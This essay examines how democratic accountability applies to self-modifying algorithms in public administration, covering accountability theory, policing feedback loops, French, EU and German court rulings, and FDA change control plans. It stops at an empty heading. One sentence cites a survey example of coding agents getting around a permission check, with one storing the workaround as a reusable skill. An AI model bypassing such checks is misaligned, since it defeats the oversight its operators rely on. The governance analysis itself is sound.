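# Democratic accountability over self-modifying algorithms that make control decisions

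## What accountability requires, and what changes when an algorithm rewrites itself

Public authorities use algorithms to decide how to treat people, or to advise the officials who decide. Police forces use them to choose where to patrol, fire departments to choose which buildings to inspect first, and school districts to appraise teachers. Busuioc (2020) collects these cases in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, along with others from bail, sentencing, immigration and welfare benefits. All involve control decisions, which direct what a person receives or may do, or how a physical or social system runs. Software that dispatches the lifts in an office tower also makes control decisions, though few people would consider those a political matter.

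Some algorithms that make control decisions keep changing after an authority puts them to work. The results of earlier decisions alter the weights, rules, memory or code that produce later ones. Such an algorithm is self-modifying, and it is free-running if it operates without a person approving each decision or each change. Democratic accountability requires those who use public power to inform bodies that answer to the public, justify themselves to those bodies and face consequences from them. It developed around ministers and officials, who can give their reasons when asked. A self-modifying algorithm makes accountability harder because the rule behind a decision may be one that nobody wrote, and it may have changed again before anyone asks about it.

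### Giving an account

"Accountability" is a popular but vague word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a much narrower definition. Under it, an actor, which may be a single official or a whole agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or the electorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

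The process has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how it did it and what resulted. The actor then has to justify itself, and the forum can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the actor faces consequences, or at least the possibility of them. According to Bovens, that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal penalties. For example, a minister may have to resign. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister about it.

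Under this definition, publishing data is not in itself accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consultation is not accountability either, because it comes before a decision and an account comes after. Control is broader than accountability. Bovens takes it to mean having power over someone, which includes orders, budgets and laws, and none of these obliges anybody to explain anything. So neither published source code nor an emergency stop switch makes anyone accountable for an algorithm, though either may help an existing forum. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, which links an actor to a forum. A program could perhaps have something like the virtue, but it is hard to see what a parliament could do to a program that would count as a consequence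 for it.

In a parliamentary democracy, the main political forums form a chain. Voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials, who take the decisions. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, follow this chain through 17 West European countries and count delegation within the cabinet as a separate step. Everyone in the middle of the chain owes an account to whoever delegated power to them and can demand one from whoever they delegated it to. If an agency wrongly stops someone's housing benefit, for example, the claimant writes to a member of parliament, who questions the minister, who questions the head of the agency, who asks the official on the case what happened.

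Norway provides an example of these stages near the top of the chain. According to the Storting's *Supervisory role*, the Norwegian parliament supervises the administration using reports from the National Audit Office and the Parliamentary Ombud, among other sources, and a cabinet that loses a formal vote of confidence must apply to resign. But accountability depends on how much each link in the chain knows about the next. Holmgren and Dahlstrom (2024) point out that parliaments have limited resources for monitoring governments, so ministers may drift from what parliament wanted. Courts, auditors, ombudsmen and professional tribunals, working alongside the chain, partly make up for this.

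Another, older difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Forums have responded by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member they can reach (rarely, because it is so unfair), or each person for his or her own part. Most public bodies officially answer through the person at the top, so ministers routinely answer for acts they neither ordered nor knew about.

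When an algorithm comes between the official and the decision, Busuioc argues, the actors are still human: the firms that supply the system and the public bodies that buy and use it. She confines the argument to cases where the algorithm informs a human decision-maker, which she takes to be the common arrangement in government. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat automation as one more act of delegation, and call it ideal only when everything the software does serves the human's goal as the human intended. The software therefore becomes part of the chain of delegation, but a committee cannot summon it to a hearing.

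### Programs that stay put and programs that do not

How much trouble the extra link causes depends on the kind of program. The simplest kind is a fixed program, such as a benefit payment formula that someone typed in line by line. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the programmer as in control of every detail. Anyone competent can inspect the code at any moment, and any errors are the programmer's. The program's response to the same input changes only if somebody edits the code.

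Many systems now in use are instead models that people train on examples, test and release. A neural network of this sort stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights. Matthias notes that no list of its rules exists, and that testers can only infer what it has learned by feeding it test cases and watching the output. Any forum therefore has less information to work with. But the model does not change between releases, so the version that testers examined in March is the one that decides cases in April. When the agency replaces it, a person chooses the new data, compares the results and releases the new version, and an auditor can ask who did this and when.

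A self-modifying algorithm changes while it is running. Matthias's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, observes the results and adjusts its own parameters. When a system does this on the job, training and use are no longer separate. For example, if a ninety-floor tower with sixteen lifts hosts a week-long conference on floor 34, good dispatching software will start parking idle lifts there and stop when the conference ends, but it can only adapt by making some mistakes. Even test cases cannot fully check what the network has stored, because it keeps changing.

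People easily confuse a model that staff retrain with an algorithm that changes itself, because both learn from fresh data. The difference lies in who commits the change. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey concerned mainly with whether safety properties survive repeated updating, offer a finer set of distinctions. They describe self-improvement along three dimensions:

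- Persistence is how long the effect of an update lasts. It may end with the task in hand, or carry over into later sessions and later versions.
- Mutable scope is what the system can alter. It may be only an output, or stored memories and tools, or the model's parameters, or even the procedure that produces and judges updates.
- Loop closure is how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention: setting the tasks, collecting feedback, proposing changes, choosing among them and putting them into effect.

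A system can score high on one of these and low on another, and none of them measures intelligence. A program that revises its answer but retains nothing from the revision has made what the survey calls a local improvement. If it carries the change into later work, that is persistent system adaptation. Gong and colleagues use "recursive development" only when the program alters the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes. In their example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task and applies it in later jobs.

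The survey's update equation describes a single round of change. The system's present state consists of the computing base it runs on, its stored memory, skills, tools and workflows, and its parameters. An updater uses this state and new experience from the system's surroundings to generate candidate changes, and an evaluator guides the selection of one. Applying that change to the present state produces the next state, from which the following round begins.

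The equation does not assume that the selected change is an improvement. It also separates proposing, selecting and committing a change, which helps with accountability because a person could be placed at any of those steps. Staff select and commit the change when an agency retrains a model, but nobody does in a fully closed loop. Gong and colleagues add that if the updater or the evaluator can also change, a record of the system has to cover those changes too. Otherwise an auditor could have a complete log of what the system selected without knowing what standard it used.

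### Two districts

A hypothetical example shows how little self-modification it takes to cause trouble. A benefits agency has 100 inspections a month to divide between two districts, A and B. In both, 5% of claims are fraudulent, but nobody knows this. Because of staffing, the agency starts with 60 inspections in A and 40 in B. From then on, an algorithm assigns 80 inspections to whichever district yielded more fraud cases the previous month and 20 to the other. It scores each district's risk by the number of cases found there.

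| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| First month: inspections | 60 | 40 |
| First month: cases found | 3 | 2 |
| Second month: inspections | 80 | 20 |
| Second month: cases found | 4 | 1 |
| Cases per 100 inspections, both months | 5 | 5 |

After two months the algorithm's risk score for A is four times its score for B. Every figure behind the score is correct. The agency catches five cheats each month, so its headline results don't reveal a problem. But the number of honest claimants visited by an inspector has risen from 57 to 76 in A and fallen from 38 to 19 in B. The rule will maintain this split as long as A yields more cases.

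This is a crude version of a model that *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses mathematically. The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district, in proportion to recorded crime. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the police officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of that colour. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run mix of colours is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start, so it need not reflect the equal rates. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the model ends up sending the officer to the district with more crime every time.

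They also ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, using the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on their estimates of drug use, the busier area should have had 56.7% of the police, but the simulation converged on sending it 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the officer is, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discounting finds by how often officers visit. If 80% of visits go to A, the system discards 80% of the finds from A and 20% of those from B. In the invented example, that leaves the same average in each district, 0.8 of a case. The remedy assumes that the crime officers find and residents report tracks the true rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call crucial. Past over-policing may have distorted the records in other ways.

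If a programmer at the supplier wrote the rule that sends 80 visits to the district with more finds, the rule has an author, and the agency accepted it when it bought the software. The risk scores and visits change by themselves each month, which is persistent adaptation in the survey's terms, but a parliamentary committee can still ask a person why the rule counts cases instead of cases per visit. If analysts at the agency review and approve the split every month, they chose it, or at least let it stand.

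It is also possible that nobody wrote the 80–20 rule. Suppose the agency told the algorithm to find as much fraud as possible and let it try different ways of dividing the visits, and it kept the 80–20 split. Somebody chose the target and should have to defend it. But here every possible division of 100 visits finds five cases on average, so the target cannot be used to distinguish a good rule from a bad one, and this one survived by luck. An official who says "the system found that A was the riskier district" would be answering honestly, but the answer would be worthless because there was no reason for the rule.

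The example also suggests that what a forum learns depends heavily on what it thinks to ask for. An auditor who requests the number of cases by district will see four against one and may well praise the agency, but would quickly see the problem by asking for cases per inspection.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias thought that learning machines raise a deeper problem than poor record-keeping. He held that a person can justly be held responsible for what happened only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody has control. If a NASA technician is steering a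 vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the cost.

Matthias argues that unpredictable behaviour becomes normal when a machine learns in use. In his example, a lift that adapts to traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this wait. Even a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run would not rule out a particular long wait. Matthias argues that supervision is often impossible, because the machine is too fast or knows more than its supervisor, and that giving up such machines is unrealistic. He concludes that there is a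 "responsibility gap", a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Two of his footnotes leave more room for holding someone responsible than they seem to. In one, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". In the other, on software that diagnoses lung cancer, he remarks that society as a whole decides to employ a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. In a democracy, however, a minister or an agency signs the procurement contract, under powers that parliament granted, and either can appear before a forum.

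The main reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys the machine remains answerable for what it does. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that people are responsible for what they do with technology, and that talk of a gap rests on mistakes about how technology develops and what responsibility is. Some of the critics Johnson reviews reject the claim that responsibility requires control. Strict liability law already makes people pay for harms they could not prevent, and engineers have a professional duty concerning dangerous products whether or not they can predict how those products will behave. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) accepts that responsibility requires control but claims that the deployer has it, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology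 has opened any gap. The debate continues, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still sorts the field into "fatalists", including Matthias, deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope, and a range of positions in between.

The appeal to the start button seems too quick, because Matthias required knowledge as well as choice, and someone who switches on a machine that will later rewrite its own rules has the choice without much of the knowledge. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, makes a better argument by setting blame aside and asking only who has to answer for the harm. In a case Kiener borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. On Kiener's view, he owes the family an answer because he caused the harm and had a duty to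 guard against harm of that kind. By the same test, many people might have to answer for harm caused by a self-driving lorry, including engineers, testers, compliance officers and users. Kiener therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility, and the practical worry becomes the old problem of many hands.

This reply seems to me already partly in practice for control decisions by public bodies, since ministers have long answered for things they did not control.

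A forum in Bovens's sense needs an actor who is obliged to explain; it can decide fault later, when it passes judgement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers the hardest case, software that AI models write, review and test with no person in charge, and observes that governance frameworks respond by making a named person accountable for the system's risks. This doesn't work where no such person exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the concern of autonomous agents whose owner nobody can find, but a benefits agency is usually easier to find.

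Accountability requires more than having someone to question. Kiener's lorry driver may discharge his duty by saying that he did his best and failed, and Kiener says explicitly that answering in this sense does not require a detailed explanation. That may be enough between a driver and a family, but it gives little to a parliament that wants to know why one district had four times as many inspections as another. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who ranks job applicants with software that she does not know is unsuited to the post. When asked, she gives her reasons truthfully, but no reasonable person should accept them. Loi and Spielkamp add that if citizens can demand answers from the agency but not from the tool's developer, their power to demand answers exists in form only. Matthias has moved in this direction too, saying in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest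 problem with AI* (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

When an algorithm modifies itself, the agency's original approval cannot justify rules that did not exist when the agency gave it. The agency in the example approved an algorithm that divided inspections in a certain way, and a year later the algorithm divides them differently. The agency can still answer for its continuing decision to leave the algorithm running, but to do so it needs to know roughly what the algorithm now does.

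## The view that a self-revising algorithm may not decide alone

Some courts require more of an agency than knowing roughly what its algorithm does. They have held that an authority may not leave certain decisions to an algorithm that can change its own rules without anyone's approval. The clearest statement of this view comes from a French case about a data protection bill.

### The French rule of 2018

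In 2018 the French parliament passed a bill adapting national law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. One article let public authorities make decisions about individuals, including decisions with legal effects, based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators referred the bill to the Conseil constitutionnel (the Constitutional Council), which can review French statutes before they come into force.

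The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records the senators' argument that an administration that decides by algorithm stops weighing individual circumstances, and that with a self-learning algorithm it does not even know which rules it has applied. The constitution gives the prime minister the power to issue regulations, and the senators thought the administration would be abandoning this power to any algorithm that defined its own rules. They also argued that nobody could publish such rules beforehand, because nobody could know what they would be.

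The Council upheld the article but read it narrowly. It held that an algorithm may assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the authority has fixed in advance, so no power to make regulations had changed hands. It then listed three conditions for a fully automated decision:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must disclose the main features of the algorithm's use to the person concerned on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as one of national defence, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
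- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it reconsiders the case. A court can also review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health, sexual orientation, and genetic and biometric data.

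The authority must keep control of the algorithm and its changes so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded from this duty that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision. An authority that has not followed the changes does not know which rule it applied, so it cannot explain the result.

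The duty to explain came from an amendment that the bill's rapporteur in the National Assembly proposed in January 2018. Forteza (2018) wrote in *Amendement n° CL237* that the aim was to stop the administration from making automatic decisions with algorithms that it no longer controls and cannot explain, and she gave deep learning as the example. The Council's bar on self-revision is narrower. It does not cover a deep neural network that staff have trained, tested and frozen, because such a network does not revise its own rules. The authority might still be unable to explain what the network did, and it would then fail the duty to explain.

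An engineer could object that explaining a decision takes good records, not prior approval. If the agency stores a copy of every version, its staff can work out later which rule applied to a claimant on 3 March, even though nobody approved that rule at the time. This objection has some force against the Council's stated reasoning, at least where the stored version is simple enough to understand. But it does not answer the senators' other objection, that the power to make rules had been handed over. The Council could reject that objection only because the authority had fixed the rules in advance. A log can show which rule the program adopted, but it cannot show that anyone with authority adopted it. The better argument for the bar may therefore be that the authority must fix the rules in advance, a point the Council used for a different purpose two paragraphs earlier.

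When an algorithm revises itself, the change applies at once to everyone it decides about. Human officials also change how they decide without asking permission, and a caseworker may grow stricter over ten years without noticing. But her drift affects only her own cases, and a claimant who appeals will probably get a different official.

The bar's legal basis is also slightly odd. The Council derived the bar from a duty that parliament had written into the statute, and then counted that duty among the safeguards that made the statute constitutional. Parliament could therefore repeal the duty, but it would have to defend the new law without a safeguard that the Council had relied on to uphold the old one.

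### University places and street cameras

The Council's next case on algorithms concerned university admissions. From 2011, a national system called APB assigned places on oversubscribed courses that were officially open to everyone with a school-leaving certificate. It ranked applicants by their education district, the order of their preferences and their family situation, and drew lots to break ties. In 2017 the data protection authority, the CNIL, gave the ministry formal notice that fully automating these decisions broke the law then in force. APB's replacement, Parcoursup, sends applications to committees at each institution, and the committees may use software to rank them.

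A students' union wanted to see these local algorithms, but parliament had exempted them from the ordinary disclosure rules. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) accepted most of the exemption. It observed that an admissions decision cannot rest exclusively on an algorithm, because a committee and then the head of the institution must assess each application on its merits. But it required each institution to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. The ruling does not rely on the bar on self-revision, and the official commentary, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), explicitly distinguishes Parcoursup from the fully automated decisions in the 2018 case.

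The issue of software that changes arose again in 2023, when parliament, preparing for the Paris Olympics, authorised a trial of algorithms that analyse images from security cameras and drones at large public events. Opposition deputies objected, among other things, that algorithms would process the images without human intervention. In decision 2023-850 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the trial after reviewing its safeguards. The software may only flag types of event that the authorities have defined in advance, it may not use facial recognition, and its alerts cannot by themselves justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

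The Council also dealt with systems that learn. As long as the software is running, people must be able to verify what kind of data it processes and whether its criteria are objective, and there must be human checks and a risk management system to prevent and correct bias or misuse. The Council concluded that the legislature had kept the software's development, its use and any later changes permanently under human control. This goes further than the 2018 rule because it covers software that only advises. But it is looser in that it does not require anyone to validate a change before the software uses it, and permanent control could mean anything from approving each update to being able to switch the system off.

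The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The Council said that the legislature, in deciding whether to make the trial permanent, would have to consider an evaluation of how effective it was and how far it intruded on privacy, and that the Council could then review its constitutionality again. In April 2025, the Council struck out a first attempt to extend the trial because the clause was unrelated to the transport security bill that contained it. Outside the trial, local authorities have little freedom to experiment. *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024), guidance from the CNIL, the French regulator, gives the example of a municipality that wants its street cameras to detect illegal dumping. The municipality may not do this without a law permitting it, and the CNIL thinks that only a specific law, following democratic debate, could make such uses legitimate.

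### Air passengers

The EU's passenger name record (PNR) directive, aimed at terrorism and serious crime, requires airlines to send booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns of travel or booking thought to indicate a risk. Staff must review every match themselves before the unit passes it on, and no authority may take a decision that seriously affects a passenger based solely on the automated processing.

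The directive did not specify where the criteria should come from. The legal researcher Thönnes (2021) noted that the directive required the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and barred any based on race, religion, political opinion and similar characteristics, but did little else to define them. Academic and policy writers at the time thought the criteria would probably be produced by self-learning algorithms, which would use data on past passengers to determine what makes a passenger suspicious.

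The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022) largely closed off that possibility. The case came from Belgium, where a human rights group had challenged the national law implementing the directive. The court's press release, headed *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), focuses mainly on confining the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary, for example by limiting checks on flights within the EU. The passage on algorithms takes up two paragraphs of a very long judgment.

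*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes paragraph 194, where the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The court was concerned above all with changes to the criteria and their weights. If a program can adjust these as it runs, nobody has determined them beforehand in any useful sense.

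In paragraph 195 the court gave a reason that does not depend on the wording of the directive. Because such technology is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. The officer reviewing the match would then have no reasons to examine, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective judicial remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. A traveller who suspects that the program flagged her because of her ethnicity has to be able to contest that before a judge. Later in the judgment the court said that judges reviewing such a decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and that the passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security prevents it.

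This argument differs from the French one, although the two lead to similar rules. The Conseil constitutionnel focused on an authority that owes someone an explanation, while the EU court was more concerned with the officials and judges who have to check the result. In Bovens's terms, the French reasoning protects the actor's ability to give an account, and the EU reasoning protects the forum's ability to judge it.

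### Police databases and travel permits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more permissive position on 16 February 2023, in a case about police software that searches and links large stores of data. The state laws of Hesse and Hamburg were worded broadly enough to allow self-learning systems. The court found both laws unconstitutional, mainly because they let the police analyse data in this way without a sufficiently serious and concrete reason. It voided Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

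The German judges cited the EU ruling and shared its worry that a learning system may move further and further from what its programmers wrote, until its results are hard to trace and the state risks losing control of it. They added that discriminatory algorithms might develop unnoticed, and that software from private companies or foreign states might be open to manipulation. They still allowed the police to use learning systems if the law provides special procedural safeguards that make up for the difficulty of tracing their results. A legislature can also exclude learning systems altogether, which makes a surveillance power less intrusive and so easier to justify.

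The next large test is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU planned to start in the last quarter of 2026. Visitors who need no visa will have to apply online before they travel. The system will compare each application with databases and with screening rules, which the ETIAS regulation describes as an algorithm enabling profiling. The rules use risk indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

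The ETIAS regulation dates from 2018, four years before the passenger ruling, but its design fits the ruling fairly well. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, must define the risk indicators, assess them before use, evaluate them afterwards, and revise or delete them, each time after consulting a board of national representatives. If an application produces no match, the system issues the permit automatically. If it matches a risk indicator, the case goes to a national official, who must assess it individually and may never refuse it automatically because of the match. So only a favourable decision is fully automated, and on paper people make every change to the indicators. Software could still suggest new indicators, and the value of the arrangement would then depend on how critically the unit examined them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave ETIAS and similar large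 databases until the end of 2030 to comply with its requirements.

| Ruling | What the algorithm does | What people do | Position on self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Decides individual cases | Reconsider on appeal | Barred as sole basis unless the authority controls and validates changes |
| France, 2020 | Ranks applicants for a committee | Decide each application | Not addressed |
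| EU, 2022 | Flags air passengers | Review every match | Barred if it can change the assessment without human intervention or review |
| Germany, 2023 | Links and analyses police data | Act on the results | Allowed only with special safeguards |
| France, 2023 | Flags events on camera | Decide how to respond | Changes must stay under human control |

### Learning, or only unreviewed learning?

None of these courts prohibited algorithms from learning. The French ruling bars an algorithm from revising itself without the authority's control and validation, and the EU court's wording is similar. An agency may still train a model on last year's cases, test it, approve it and use it until the next version is ready. In Gong and colleagues' terms, it could even let the algorithm generate candidate changes continuously, provided that an official decides which ones to commit, or put into effect.

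Some lawyers nevertheless read the EU ruling as a de facto ban on machine learning in passenger screening. Paragraph 194 does not support them, since a frozen model modifies nothing. Paragraph 195 gives them a better argument, because a frozen neural network can be just as opaque as one that is still learning. A unit that wanted to use a frozen network would probably have to show that its officers, and later a judge, could find out why it flagged someone. It is hard to see how a large network would pass that test, though a short list of weighted criteria easily would.

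Other lawmakers preferred to rule out learning algorithms altogether. A French Senate amendment, reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), would have allowed fully automated decisions only where they strictly apply legal provisions to facts that someone has already established and classified by other means. Under such a rule, a computer could calculate a housing benefit once a caseworker had established who lives in the flat, but it could not infer a second adult from electricity bills. The rule is easy to administer and leaves an algorithm nothing to learn, but it also excludes systems that an authority could validate.

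The amendment also allows automation, under a separate heading, for acts that the administration takes under its powers of inspection and investigation. This matters for the benefits agency that divides its visits between two districts. Choosing whom to inspect may not count as an individual decision with legal effects, since the inspector who visits has not yet decided anything. If so, the French rule of 2018 does not apply to the algorithm, even though the algorithm sends four times as many inspectors to one district as to the other. The EU ruling fits this problem better because passenger screening is also a way of choosing whom to examine.

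Even where the French validation requirement applies, the courts have not said what validation must consist of. Suppose a manager at the agency looks at the monthly figures, sees four cases of fraud in district A against one in B, and approves the 80–20 split. She has validated the change, and she can tell anyone in district A who asks that the inspector came because more fraud had turned up there. That explanation is detailed enough, intelligible and accurate, but the split is still a bad rule. The requirement ensures that an identifiable person adopted the rule and can be made to defend it. The agency would have no such person if the algorithm had adopted the split on its own. How often such a person notices the mistake is an empirical question.

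### When an official signs every result

The 2018 rule covers decisions based solely on an algorithm. If an official signs each decision, the algorithm is no longer the sole basis, and the authority could argue that the ban does not apply, even if the algorithm rewrites itself every night.

Parcoursup shows how small the human part in a decision may be. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, about half of the courses in 2019 used a ministry spreadsheet that ranks applicants by weighted marks. The committee must also enter its own mark after reading the file, and it keeps a written record whenever it changes a figure by hand. The platform's ethics committee told parliament that the law forbids automatic decisions here and requires individual examination. The Court of Auditors reported in February 2020 that the committees' work was increasingly automated and that they used software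 for the first sorting, and it recommended publishing the algorithms. These spreadsheets do not rewrite themselves, but the 2018 rule as worded would not stop an institution from replacing its spreadsheet with a program that does.

Requiring a person to sign off on a decision can also reduce disclosure about the algorithm behind it. French law ordinarily requires an authority to disclose the rules of any algorithm on which a decision wholly or partly rests. Parliament exempted the admissions committees, and the Council accepted this partly because people make the final choice. Applicants therefore got less information about the algorithm because a committee was involved, even though the committee may have followed the algorithm's ranking closely.

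In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a French minister stated that human intervention in a decision must be real and not merely formal. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, has observed that the line between human and automated decisions is often blurred, hence the term "quasi-automated" decision-making. Requiring real intervention helps, but someone has to prove that it was missing, and a claimant who receives a signed letter cannot tell how long the official spent considering her case.

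The EU directive on passenger data already required a person to review every match, so an algorithm could not decide alone, but the EU court still excluded self-revising systems. It reasoned that the review would be meaningless if the reviewer could not tell why the program had produced the match. On this reasoning, an official's approval cannot make up for the missing explanation. The same court later held, in a case on credit scoring, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

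Under the present French wording, an authority can escape the rule by hiring someone to approve the algorithm's decisions as a formality. A legislature could close this loophole by dropping the word "sole" and asking how much influence the algorithm has. The law would then need a threshold, or even a spreadsheet that sorts a list would need validation. A threshold would be awkward to draft and less simple than the present wording, though courts often deal with questions of degree.

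### What the rule costs in accuracy

Defenders of free-running systems say waiting for approval makes an algorithm worse. Fraudsters change their methods and smugglers change their routes, so criteria that worked in January may be useless by June. Fixed criteria are also easier for their targets to work out and avoid.

The loss depends mainly on how long the authority waits between approvals. In an invented example, a freshly updated algorithm finds fraud in 10% of the inspections it recommends, and that rate falls by 0.02 percentage points for each day since the last update. The average loss over an interval of T days is then 0.02 × T/2 points. An agency that carries out 1,000 inspections a month would find about 100 cases a month with continuous updating, 97 if an official validates a new version every 30 days, and 64 if validation happens once a year. Most of the loss under annual validation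 comes from the agency's slowness, which better staffing could reduce.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of letting the system update freely, because it assumes that every update is an improvement. The agency with two districts gained nothing when its algorithm moved visits from B to A, since both allocations found five cases. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation for Oakland, continuous updating moved policing further from the distribution supported by estimates of drug use. Validation would sometimes block such changes, and the calculation should credit it with the accuracy this saves.

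The EU court noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six air passengers flagged by automated processing were false matches. A learning system might have done better, but it might also have learned from the false matches if nobody had corrected the records first. The figure shows why the court put so much weight on a reviewer who can understand a match, since most of that reviewer's work is clearing people who should not have been flagged.

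Officials can't validate each adjustment to an algorithm that controls a power grid or a set of traffic lights, where conditions change by the minute. The French rule does not require this, because such systems do not take administrative decisions about individuals. For these systems, and for agencies that find monthly validation too slow, the obvious compromise is to approve a range of changes beforehand and let the algorithm revise itself within that range.

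## The view that permitted changes should be approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has worked out this compromise in the most detail. The agency ordinarily evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that wants to change it later generally has to apply again, so a company that retrained its software every three months could spend much of its time on applications.

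In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A device's maker includes in its application a list of the changes it expects to make. If FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and FDA issued final guidance two years later. In the August 2025 reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, FDA asks for a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

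Approving changes in advance is attractive because it speeds up updates, but it can also keep companies honest. A company that has to choose its test before it retrains the model cannot pick one afterwards because the new version passes it. If a patient is later harmed, investigators can compare what the company did with what it promised to do.

### What a plan contains

In the December 2024 text of the guidance, FDA wants the plan's description of modifications to contain a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another brand of scanner, or adapt the device to a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data. All of these changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital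 will get the same update or each will get its own.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect new data, retrain the algorithm, and test and release each new version. Developers may not use the test data while they build the new version, and the maker must set the pass mark beforehand. If a version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release the version. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

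The tests should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. Suppose a new version is allowed to detect up to five percentage points fewer cases than the version it replaces. Three updates that each lose four points would all pass, and the device would end up twelve points worse than the one the FDA authorised. A comparison with the original under the same limit would stop the second update.

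In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests deal with those risks. The assessment must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a fixed margin of the original's. If the new model passes, the maker updates the labelling, informs users and releases it. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

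Every plan has a title and a version number, which FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. A maker that wants to change the plan itself will generally have to apply again. The labelling should state that the device has a plan and, as changes take effect, describe them and the device's current performance.

Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. But the agency does not routinely see the test results for each update, which the maker keeps in its own quality records. When the maker next applies to FDA for something else, it should summarise the changes it has made, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

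### Automatic changes and changes that a person releases

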